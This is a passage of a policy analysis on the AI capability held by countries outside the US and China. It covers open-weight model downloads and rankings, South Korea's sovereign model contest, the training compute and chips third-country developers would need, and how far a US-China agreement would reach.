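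Repeat downloads can reflect real use, as when a company starts new servers every morning and loads Qwen onto each of them. But another company might download a model once, store it and serve it to a million customers, as Lambert and Brand point out. Neither way of counting measures how much people use a model.

Downloads from other websites are missing too. Some Chinese developers' models can also be downloaded from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Including it would probably raise China's share and lower other countries' shares.

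OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, offers a more direct measure of use than downloads. Chinese models handled 73% of the text processed by its most popular open models in January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. That leaves at most 27% for the United States and all third countries together. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because its users and models are a limited selection. Lambert and Brand accept the data as a supplement because they show the same broad trend as downloads.

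### Downloads since March 2026

Alibaba's lead has probably grown since then. Rai reports that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026. In February, Lambert and Brand counted 154 million downloads of Qwen models in a month, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the larger figure could also include repeat downloads, other kinds of model or other websites.

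Hugging Face put China's share of downloads at 41% for the year before its March 2026 report. This is close to the dashboard's 44% and far above the study's 17.1%. The 17.1% and 41% figures don't belong in one series, so they don't show that China's share more than doubled in a few months.

Interconnects, the publication where Lambert and Brand work, now updates its counts daily. In August 2026 it opened a public dashboard of downloads and derived models by region, described in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

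### Places among the most capable open models

Other countries had a stronger position among the best open-weight models in 2024 than they have now. When Mistral Large 2 came out that July, the only open-weight model that clearly scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Meta's largest Llama model.

As of January 2026, six of the top ten open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index were Chinese and three were American, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. The only other model in the top ten was LG AI Research's K-EXAONE, in seventh place. The ranking comes from LG's own announcement, although Artificial Analysis ran the tests.

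Chinese companies have held the top places since then. Hugging Face found that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026 (reported in Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos con pesos abiertos* shows that the four leading models in mid-2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek. By November, Tencent had replaced MiniMax in the top four.

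The next table lists leading open-weight models in November 2026. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, except Tencent's, which is a range based on the model's position in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

| Model | Developer | Country | Index score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 33 to 46 | not listed |
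| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 | 552 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | 753 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | 594 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | 1 trillion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | China | 30 | 560 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 20 | 27 billion |

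Mistral Large 4 ranks eighth at best. It is probably in the top ten if only each developer's best open model counts, but it could fall outside it if every version of a model counts separately, because companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek have several strong models each.

Five of the models above Mistral are within seven points of it, so a modest improvement could move Mistral up to third. Catching Moonshot would be much harder because its Kimi K3.1 Pro is 20 points ahead. Size alone does not explain Mistral's position, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher with half as many parameters.

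The ranking may also leave out good South Korean models that still have no scores on the current version of the index. If Motif 3 counts as open-weight, it ranked around fifth or sixth among developers in August, higher than K-EXAONE did in January.

But its estimated score on the current version would put it below Mistral Large 4 and probably outside the top ten. A newer South Korean model could do better. For now, one French company is the only developer from outside the United States and China near the top of the open-weight ranking, as it was in 2024.

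## Does a downloaded model count as capability a country holds?

A downloaded model adds to what people in a country can do with AI now, but not to the country's ability to build a better one. This difference is large for countries other than the United States and China. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone with enough chips could then run a model about 15 points above Mistral Medium 3.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mistral's model was the highest-scoring one from outside the two countries at the time. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a country that only downloads models can stay fairly close to the frontier.

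### A Chinese model on a French company's servers

Mistral AI now sells access to GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Artificial Analysis lists it among 11 models that Mistral serves. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announced on 11 August that the company would offer other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2, on the same infrastructure as its own models. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) says the company runs the model unmodified. Since 29 September, Mistral has directed new projects to the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

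GLM-5.2 has been on Hugging Face under the MIT licence since 16 June, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026). That licence lets anyone, including a competitor, use, change and sell the model, so Mistral did not need a special deal with Z.ai.

By ECI scores, the best model Mistral had built was about 20 months behind the frontier on the day of the announcement, while the Chinese model it had just added was about nine months behind. Mistral Large 4 has closed much of that distance since October, but it still scores below GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

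Mistral presents the service as a form of sovereignty, because customers can choose which model they use and whether it runs in Europe or the United States. A French company may therefore be running a Chinese model in the United States.

### What can a country do with a copy?

The simplest way to use a downloaded model is to run it unchanged, which doesn't require the developer's continued permission. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions later ended, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Z.ai has no comparable way to withdraw a copy of GLM-5.2 already downloaded to a server in Paris.

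A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular job. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Alibaba's Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models built on Qwen models. Fine-tuning seems to be much rarer for the largest models. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed copies but only three fine-tuned versions, although companies may keep others private.

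Further training can make a model much more capable. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge collection of text. GLM-5.3 scored 54 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, up from 24 for GLM-5.2. A company in another country could try to improve GLM-5.2 in the same way, but it would probably gain less without Z.ai's data and methods.

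Some developers build a national or regional model on a foreign one. In December 2023, South Korea's Upstage released SOLAR, built on the French model Mistral 7B, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*. The Saudi company HUMAIN and Mistral plan to develop models strong in Arabic as part of a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros. Mistral describes sovereign AI as including models that customers adapt from open weights and own.

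Working with a foreign base model may also help a company learn to train its own. Two years after SOLAR, Upstage had trained a model ten times the size from scratch, though one company's history isn't enough to show that the earlier work was the reason.

### What does a copy leave out?

A downloaded model does not come with the means of making the next one. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data and code, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Nobody can recover the full training data and methods from the model's parameters. Mistral disclosed nothing about the data behind Mistral 7B, so Upstage could build on that model but could not repeat Mistral's work.

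Licences can also restrict what holders do with a model. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) notes that a business making more than $20 million a year from serving models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3. This may be one reason Mistral started with GLM-5.2 instead of the stronger Kimi model. Such terms restrain companies that sell their services openly but would do little to stop criminals.

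### How much hardware does one copy need?

One server can run GLM-5.2. A compressed version of the model stores each of its 753 billion parameters in about one byte, so the weights take up roughly 753 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB, has 1,128 GB, which leaves about 375 GB for the text the model is working on. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the compressed version's page in Dell's section of Hugging Face, lists this kind of server as compatible.

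The next table applies the same assumptions to a smaller and a larger model. It gives the minimum for one running copy, with all the parameters in the chips' own memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Eight-chip H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250 billion | 250 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 753 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 3 |

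A server can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a national service would need many servers. But even E2E Networks' site in India, one of the smallest described earlier, has 1,024 chips, enough to run 128 copies of GLM-5.2 at eight chips per copy.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* recommends eight H200s for running the model and reports that training took 2 million chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200s. If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H200s, eight H200s would have needed about 70 years to train the model.

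### How did South Korea decide which models were its own?

The organisers of South Korea's national model contest had to decide how much foreign material a domestic model could contain. According to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the science ministry wanted models that a South Korean team had designed and trained itself, not fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that teams could use open-source tools but had to train the whole model from scratch. They also had to follow open-source licensing rules, and no outside licence could limit the country's control of the model.

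The first dispute began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Seok-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, an earlier Z.ai model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found that parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, were 96.8% similar. This is weak evidence of copying, because these parameters usually start at the same value in every model and may change little during training.

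Digital Today reported that Upstage responded the next day by showing its training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 industry and government officials, and that Ko apologised after the briefing for causing confusion. The ministry later said that Upstage and SK Telecom had fallen short in how they credited earlier work, but experts treated this as an ethical fault and not a reason to fail them.

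Naver Cloud, by contrast, was eliminated from the national AI project. Its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder turns pictures or sound into numbers that a language model can process. Naver compared the vision encoder to an optic nerve, which only passes signals to the brain. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* disputes the comparison because the encoder also helps interpret the image. The article reports that the encoder made up about 12% of the model's parameters.

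On 15 January, the ministry disqualified Naver, although its model had passed the benchmark tests. According to the translated briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), vice minister Ryu Je-myeong said that developers often use outside encoders, but that Naver had left the weights frozen instead of training them itself. Naver did not say it had its own encoders until after the evaluation had ended. It accepted the decision and did not apply again. In June, Naver Cloud (2026) described how it had built the vision and audio encoders for a smaller model.

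Naver may not have known exactly what the rules allowed. Kan and colleagues write that the government settled them only after the teams had submitted their models, deciding that teams could use foreign designs but had to train even auxiliary parts from scratch. The ministry said Naver had not asked about the encoders in advance. It promised more specific criteria for the next round, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

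South Korean academics disagreed about how independent a national model must be. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University said that it must not carry a risk of technological dependence, especially if it will run in critical infrastructure. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that a team need not build everything from scratch, as long as it has the right to modify and operate the model.

The ministry's rule seems too strict about components such as encoders, but right about the core model, as a measure of capability. Naver had trained most of its model and could replace the encoders, so their origin is little evidence of whether it could build a language model without foreign help. A model like SOLAR, whose core came from France, is much weaker evidence of what its developer could do alone. Independence was also only a minimum requirement. Motif designed its own architecture and wrote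 its own low-level software, as Money Today notes, but still finished last in the second round.

### Should an agreement count producers or holders?

The case for counting only producers is that they decide how capable the best models become and whether anyone else gets a copy. Kan and colleagues argue that a country can fully end its dependence only by training its own model and running it on its own chips. They imagine an organisation in 2028 that must keep its data in-house for security reasons and has to use a 2027 model because no developer has published a better one.

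The South Korean government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in a project to compete with the leading Chinese open models (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). South Korean companies can already download many of those models for free, so the investment makes sense only if the government sees value in being able to produce models, beyond having the models themselves.

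Counting producers makes sense for risks from advancing the frontier, such as developers cutting corners on safety in a race, or a new system that its developer cannot control. A company that only runs GLM-5.2 adds little to these risks, except by giving Z.ai's competitors a reason to move faster.

Misuse, by contrast, requires only a copy of the model and the computing power to run it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights for cyberattacks. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking skills developed faster than the company expected. The model scores 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench it scores 54, compared with more than 75 for the best closed models. A person with a copy of GLM-5.3 therefore has roughly frontier-level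 help in finding flaws, but less help in exploiting them.

A country's share of capability matters little for misuse, however, because every country with a few suitable servers can run the same published models, and an attacker can rent a server somewhere else. Countries differ mainly in how many copies they can run at once, which depends on their chips. The best chance to prevent misuse of a dangerous open model comes before publication, when the developer's own government can still stop the release. Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover whether to release them, but it could not recall the copies after release.

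### What if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights?

On 16 October 2026, China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. PBS News reports that they could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit.

The draft leaves a lot of room for open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against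 security. The government also has a strategic reason to allow more releases, because open weights are, as the Jamestown Foundation describes them, a hedge against American limits on chip exports.

The Artificial Analysis scores from November 2026 show roughly what other countries would lose under a ban. The size limit alone could block Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight score would then fall from 46 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 33, unless Tencent's Hy4, whose size is not listed, is also below the limit. Without any Chinese models, the best score would be 31, from Thinking Machines, and Mistral would rise from eighth place to second.

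A halt would therefore raise third countries' share of open-weight output while reducing the capability available to them. They would keep the copies they already had, but those would fall further behind the frontier. Kimi K3 was about four months behind at its release and would be about 16 months behind a year later.

Third countries' own models might soon overtake that fixed stock. Mistral Large 4's estimated ECI score is only a point or two below Kimi K3's, although the estimate could be off by more than that. If these countries' models did overtake the stock, counting capability by who holds it would give almost the same result as counting it by who produces it, apart from any American open models that were better than theirs.

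The proposed controls do not cover access through websites, apps or a developer's own servers. If Beijing blocked the release of a model's weights, people in other countries might still be able to pay to use the model. They would then depend on the developer's permission, as they already do with closed American models.

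## What would a developer elsewhere need to train a frontier model?

A developer outside the United States and China could match the computing power used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models by running about 14,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for three months. Mistral AI already has almost that many chips of the same generation, and the South Korean government wants to buy 10,000 newer ones. But one training run of that size would occupy less than 3% of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and a newcomer would have to learn methods that the leading companies keep secret.

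### How much computing power do the chips supply?

The number of operations in a training run is:

chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. The figures below assume 40% utilisation, as Epoch AI did for Llama 2, and a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds). They also assume a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for Nvidia's H200 and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for the B200.

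Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, according to *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). In 90 days, those chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million). The table gives the same calculation for other groups of chips and shows how long each would take to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 years |
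| 3,000 H200s (Mistral Large 3) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 B200s | 7 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| 13,800 Blackwell chips (Mistral's Bruno site) | about 10²⁶ | 3 months |

The Large 3 figure is only what the chips could have done, because Mistral doesn't say how long the training run lasted. The model's size allows a rough check. Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter for each token, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train it on about 38 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text even for a large model, so Mistral may well have used less computing power.

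The estimate for 1,000 B200s is consistent with a figure from Upstage, a South Korean developer. Upstage reported 2 million chip-hours for Solar Open 2, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP assuming the same speed and utilisation.

These speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips work faster with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Speed usually doubles on older Nvidia chips and increases 4.4-fold on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A developer that can train well at the lower precision could therefore roughly double the figures in the table.

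### How much do leading models use?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

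This makes training a frontier model look much more feasible for a developer outside the United States and China. Ten thousand B200s could supply 70% of that amount of compute in 90 days, and all of it in about four months.

However, "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could be among them, and guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. That would take about 214,000 B200s for 90 days, more than 15 times as many chips as Mistral has at Bruno. These are one commenter's guesses, and Nesov had to lower earlier ones after Kaplan's disclosure. Still, they are a reason not to assume that 10²⁶ is enough to train the very best model.

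A developer without Anthropic's methods also gets a less capable model from the same amount of computing power. Two developers that each use 10²⁶ FLOP can produce very different models.

### Why is the final run only a small part of the cost?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Such a run would have used less than 3% of that capacity.

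Much of that other work is research. A new training method may look good on paper and fail in practice, so researchers try it on smaller models first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how staff and chips combine, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If Mistral had as much research labour as Anthropic, and both companies devoted the same share of their chips to research, Mistral would make progress about a fifth as fast. Bruno has about 3% of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and 0.03^0.45 is about 0.2. The exponents are rough, and the formula describes the discovery of new methods, so it exaggerates the handicap of a company that can copy some of them. But it shows why hiring good researchers isn't enough if they have too few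 chips to work with.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A developer therefore has to pay for practice tasks and the model's many attempts at each one, as well as for pretraining.

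Good data are expensive too. The South Korean government's proposed 2027 budget sets aside 800 billion won, about $600 million, to build a high-quality dataset of roughly 1 trillion tokens, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is little text for a frontier model, which suggests the government wants to supplement ordinary web text with better material.

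The same budget includes 250 billion won for a free national chatbot and related services. Officials expect to rent about 2,000 B200s with the money and serve 10 million users a day. Serving the public would therefore take twice as many chips as the government has promised each team for training.

### South Korea's plan

In July 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and deputy prime minister, told President Lee Jae-myung that companies in the national model contest were getting 753 B200 GPUs each. Bae said they could match Anthropic's Mythos with about 10,000. The exchange appears in 서 (2026), *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발*. Lee wanted the country to prepare as if the United States would cut off access to Mythos. He compared relying on it to having the front gate guarded by somebody else, who might take offence, throw it open and leave.

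Four days later, Bae said the project would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which would cost 3.5 trillion won (about $2.6 billion) at current prices (정, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “베라루빈 1만장 추가 확보 총력”…AI 토큰 수출 국가 전환 의지*). Other equipment and software would bring the total to almost 4 trillion won.

The 10,000 B200s in the table therefore underestimate what this fleet could do. The headline *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) puts Vera Rubin's speed at 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, over 15 times the figure assumed here for a B200. Most of that difference probably comes from counting low-precision arithmetic. If Vera Rubin chips were only twice as fast as B200s in training, 10,000 of them would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but only about half of what Nesov guesses Fable 5 took.

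The contest's current support is much smaller. After the second round, the government promised more chips to SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research, but reports differ on how many. Kim writes that each team would get 1,000 GPUs and 40 billion won. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports an increase in government support "for the three teams" from 768 B200s to around 1,000, which could be the total for all three.

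The figure of 1,000 almost certainly means 1,000 chips for each team. The starting figure of 768 is close to the 753 per company that Bae had given a month earlier, and a total of 1,000 would have cut each team's share to about 333. In October, vice minister Ryu Je-myeong also spoke of 1,000 chips per company, and said that this was too few to keep up with frontier models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*).

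South Korea's difficulty is partly that its resources are spread out. The government was already spending 2 trillion won in 2026 on 10,000 advanced chips, including some Vera Rubins, through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, but it bought them to support the country's whole AI industry. According to Money Today, Ryu said companies and experts broadly agreed that catching up would require putting resources in one place, and the ministry had been considering this since August.

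Most of the 4.7 trillion won the South Korean government would put into the planned frontier project would go on chips, and participating companies would have to match the investment with private money, Nam reports. The government could choose a startup or a company that was never in the contest. As of October, it had not decided whether to allow foreign investors.

Ryu's stated aim was more modest than Bae's. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and proposed to come close to the best Chinese models. His aim seems to fit the budget better, because even with full private matching, the project would have about $7 billion and far fewer chips than the leading American developers.

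### Mistral's chips and money

Mistral has raised nearly as much as the South Korean government plans to invest, without a national contest. It closed a €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) funding round in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). It had already borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*).

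The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, compared with $260,000 in Bae's estimate. The Vera Rubin chips in that estimate are newer and faster, and the loan may not have covered the full price of Mistral's chips, but the difference is still large. If South Korea can buy at closer to Mistral's price, it will get many more chips for the same money.

Mistral also plans to have up to 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Europe by 2030, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). OpenAI was running about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that rate, Mistral would have 26 times the computing power of Bruno, and more if it installed newer chips. Mistral would be about half as large as OpenAI was five years earlier.

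Much of this capacity will not be available for training. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM as buyers of multi-year units of computing power from the planned data centres. Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

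These contracts bring in money and make it easier for Mistral to borrow for a site that it could never fill with its own work. But Mistral can't train its next model on chips that are running Microsoft's services, so it could end up as a successful cloud company whose own models remain a year behind.

### What makes it easier to catch up?

The computing power needed to match an old frontier model falls quickly as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it fell about threefold a year. Their data ended in 2023 and mainly covered pretraining. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual fall, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including later stages of training.

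The next table shows how long a developer would have to wait, at these rates, for methods to improve enough that a 90-day run could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | With 1,000 B200s | With 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 29 months | 4 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 2 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 1 month |

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the waits would be 11 to 41 months with 1,000 chips and 4 to 16 months with 10,000.

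Motif's experience fits the faster rates better. The company joined South Korea's contest in February 2026, had support on the scale of several hundred B200s, and in August presented a model that was probably 8 to 12 months behind the frontier. At a threefold rate, a team with so few chips should have been more than two years behind. This is weak evidence. Motif may have had other chips, and the frontier model it matched may have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The faster estimate could also be too high if newer models are better tuned to benchmarks than older ones.

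The waits are based on the assumption that the developer's methods are as efficient as anyone's. Open-weight releases make that efficiency easier to achieve because anyone who downloads a model can see its structure.

A developer can also train its model on answers written by a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model learns to imitate the steps the stronger model takes to work through a difficult problem, without having to discover them itself. American companies restrict distillation in their terms of service, but GLM-5.2's licence permits almost any use. Distillation works very well for catching up quickly but much less well for taking the lead, because the new model mostly learns what the stronger model can already do.

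### What makes it harder?

Leading companies are publishing less of what would help their rivals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If that information is as valuable as Anthropic believes, developers outside the United States and China will have to rediscover it or wait for it to leak.

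Some methods may also help large developers more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. A team limited to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP might copy a method from a run 100 times larger and gain little from it. This should matter less to Mistral or to a Korean project with 10,000 Vera Rubins, because both could train at close to the scale of most 2026 Claude models.

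Progress inside the leading companies also seems to be accelerating. METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half after accounting for the research compute Anthropic would have added to make use of the extra AI labour.

The disagreement matters for countries trying to catch up. If AI tools cause most of the acceleration, a company in Seoul can get part of the same benefit by paying for Claude. If the extra chips cause much of it, access to the tools won't be enough. In either case, Anthropic's own staff may have better tools than anyone in Seoul can buy. 机器之心 reports that by December Anthropic had trained three models it had not released, and that the one from November was well ahead of Fable 5.2, its best public model.

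Faster research will not necessarily widen the gap in capability. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved four to ten times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement on measures of what the models can do has not sped up nearly as much.

Chips could be hard to get even for a developer with money. Daniel Roberts, who runs the data-centre company IREN, says the supply of computing power has almost no chance of catching up with demand, partly because connecting new sites to the electricity grid takes so long (유, 2026, *"AI 컴퓨팅 공급, 수요 절대 못 따라잡는다"…아이렌 CEO, '300억 달러' 투자 검토*). IREN profits when customers believe this, so his claim is not strong evidence. A shortage would probably delay a 10,000-chip project rather than prevent it, since South Korea's separate national programme is for 260,000 Blackwell chips.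 A US export ban would be a much greater obstacle.

On balance, a developer can stay about a year behind the frontier fairly cheaply, because better methods and stronger models to learn from lower the cost of matching existing capabilities. Catching up completely is very expensive, because secrecy, research compute and unreleased models protect the leaders' advantage.

### Who could try, and when?

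Mistral could attempt a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, because the chips at Bruno are already running. It would have to devote the whole site to that run for three months, or rent chips elsewhere for its customers and experiments. With good methods, the resulting model could match the best public models of 2026. Mistral is unlikely to catch up with the frontier until its larger data centres open, around 2030, and even then it would have to keep enough of the new chips for itself.

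South Korea's project would start later. The government planned to call for applicants in December 2026, as soon as parliament passed the budget, and to choose whom to fund around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The winner would then need to install the chips, run experiments and train the model. Late 2027 looks like the earliest date for a first result, and 2028 seems more likely. By then, the Chinese models that Ryu wants to match will have improved too. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG are the obvious candidates, but Motif would also be credible if it applies, given its index score.

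The Gulf states could have far more chips than either. If Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN installed all 600,000 chips it has planned or announced, they could supply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run. But HUMAIN will probably rent many of them to foreign companies. The best Emirati model, K2 Horizon, also scores well below Mistral Large 4. A Gulf developer would probably need to recruit an experienced team or work with a company such as Mistral to make a serious attempt at a frontier model before 2028.

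Japan, Canada and India are less likely to produce a challenger soon. SoftBank's 4,000 Blackwell chips in Japan could supply nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a good model with current methods but not one at the frontier. Canada's Cohere has trained general-purpose models, but its Command A+ scores far below Mistral Large 4. E2E Networks' site in India has only about as many chips as one South Korean team was allocated.

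## How many of the relevant developers would a US–China agreement cover?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover every developer now at the frontier, as long as Google counts as American, and 17 of the 20 developers that had scores on the current Artificial Analysis index at the end of October 2026. It would cover a smaller share of the relevant developers if it limited smaller training runs. No developer from a third country is known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but at least three, and probably eight, have used more than 10²⁴.

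The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has yet publicly accepted a limit on the models its companies may train.

### What have the two governments agreed so far?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in New York (CCTV News, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

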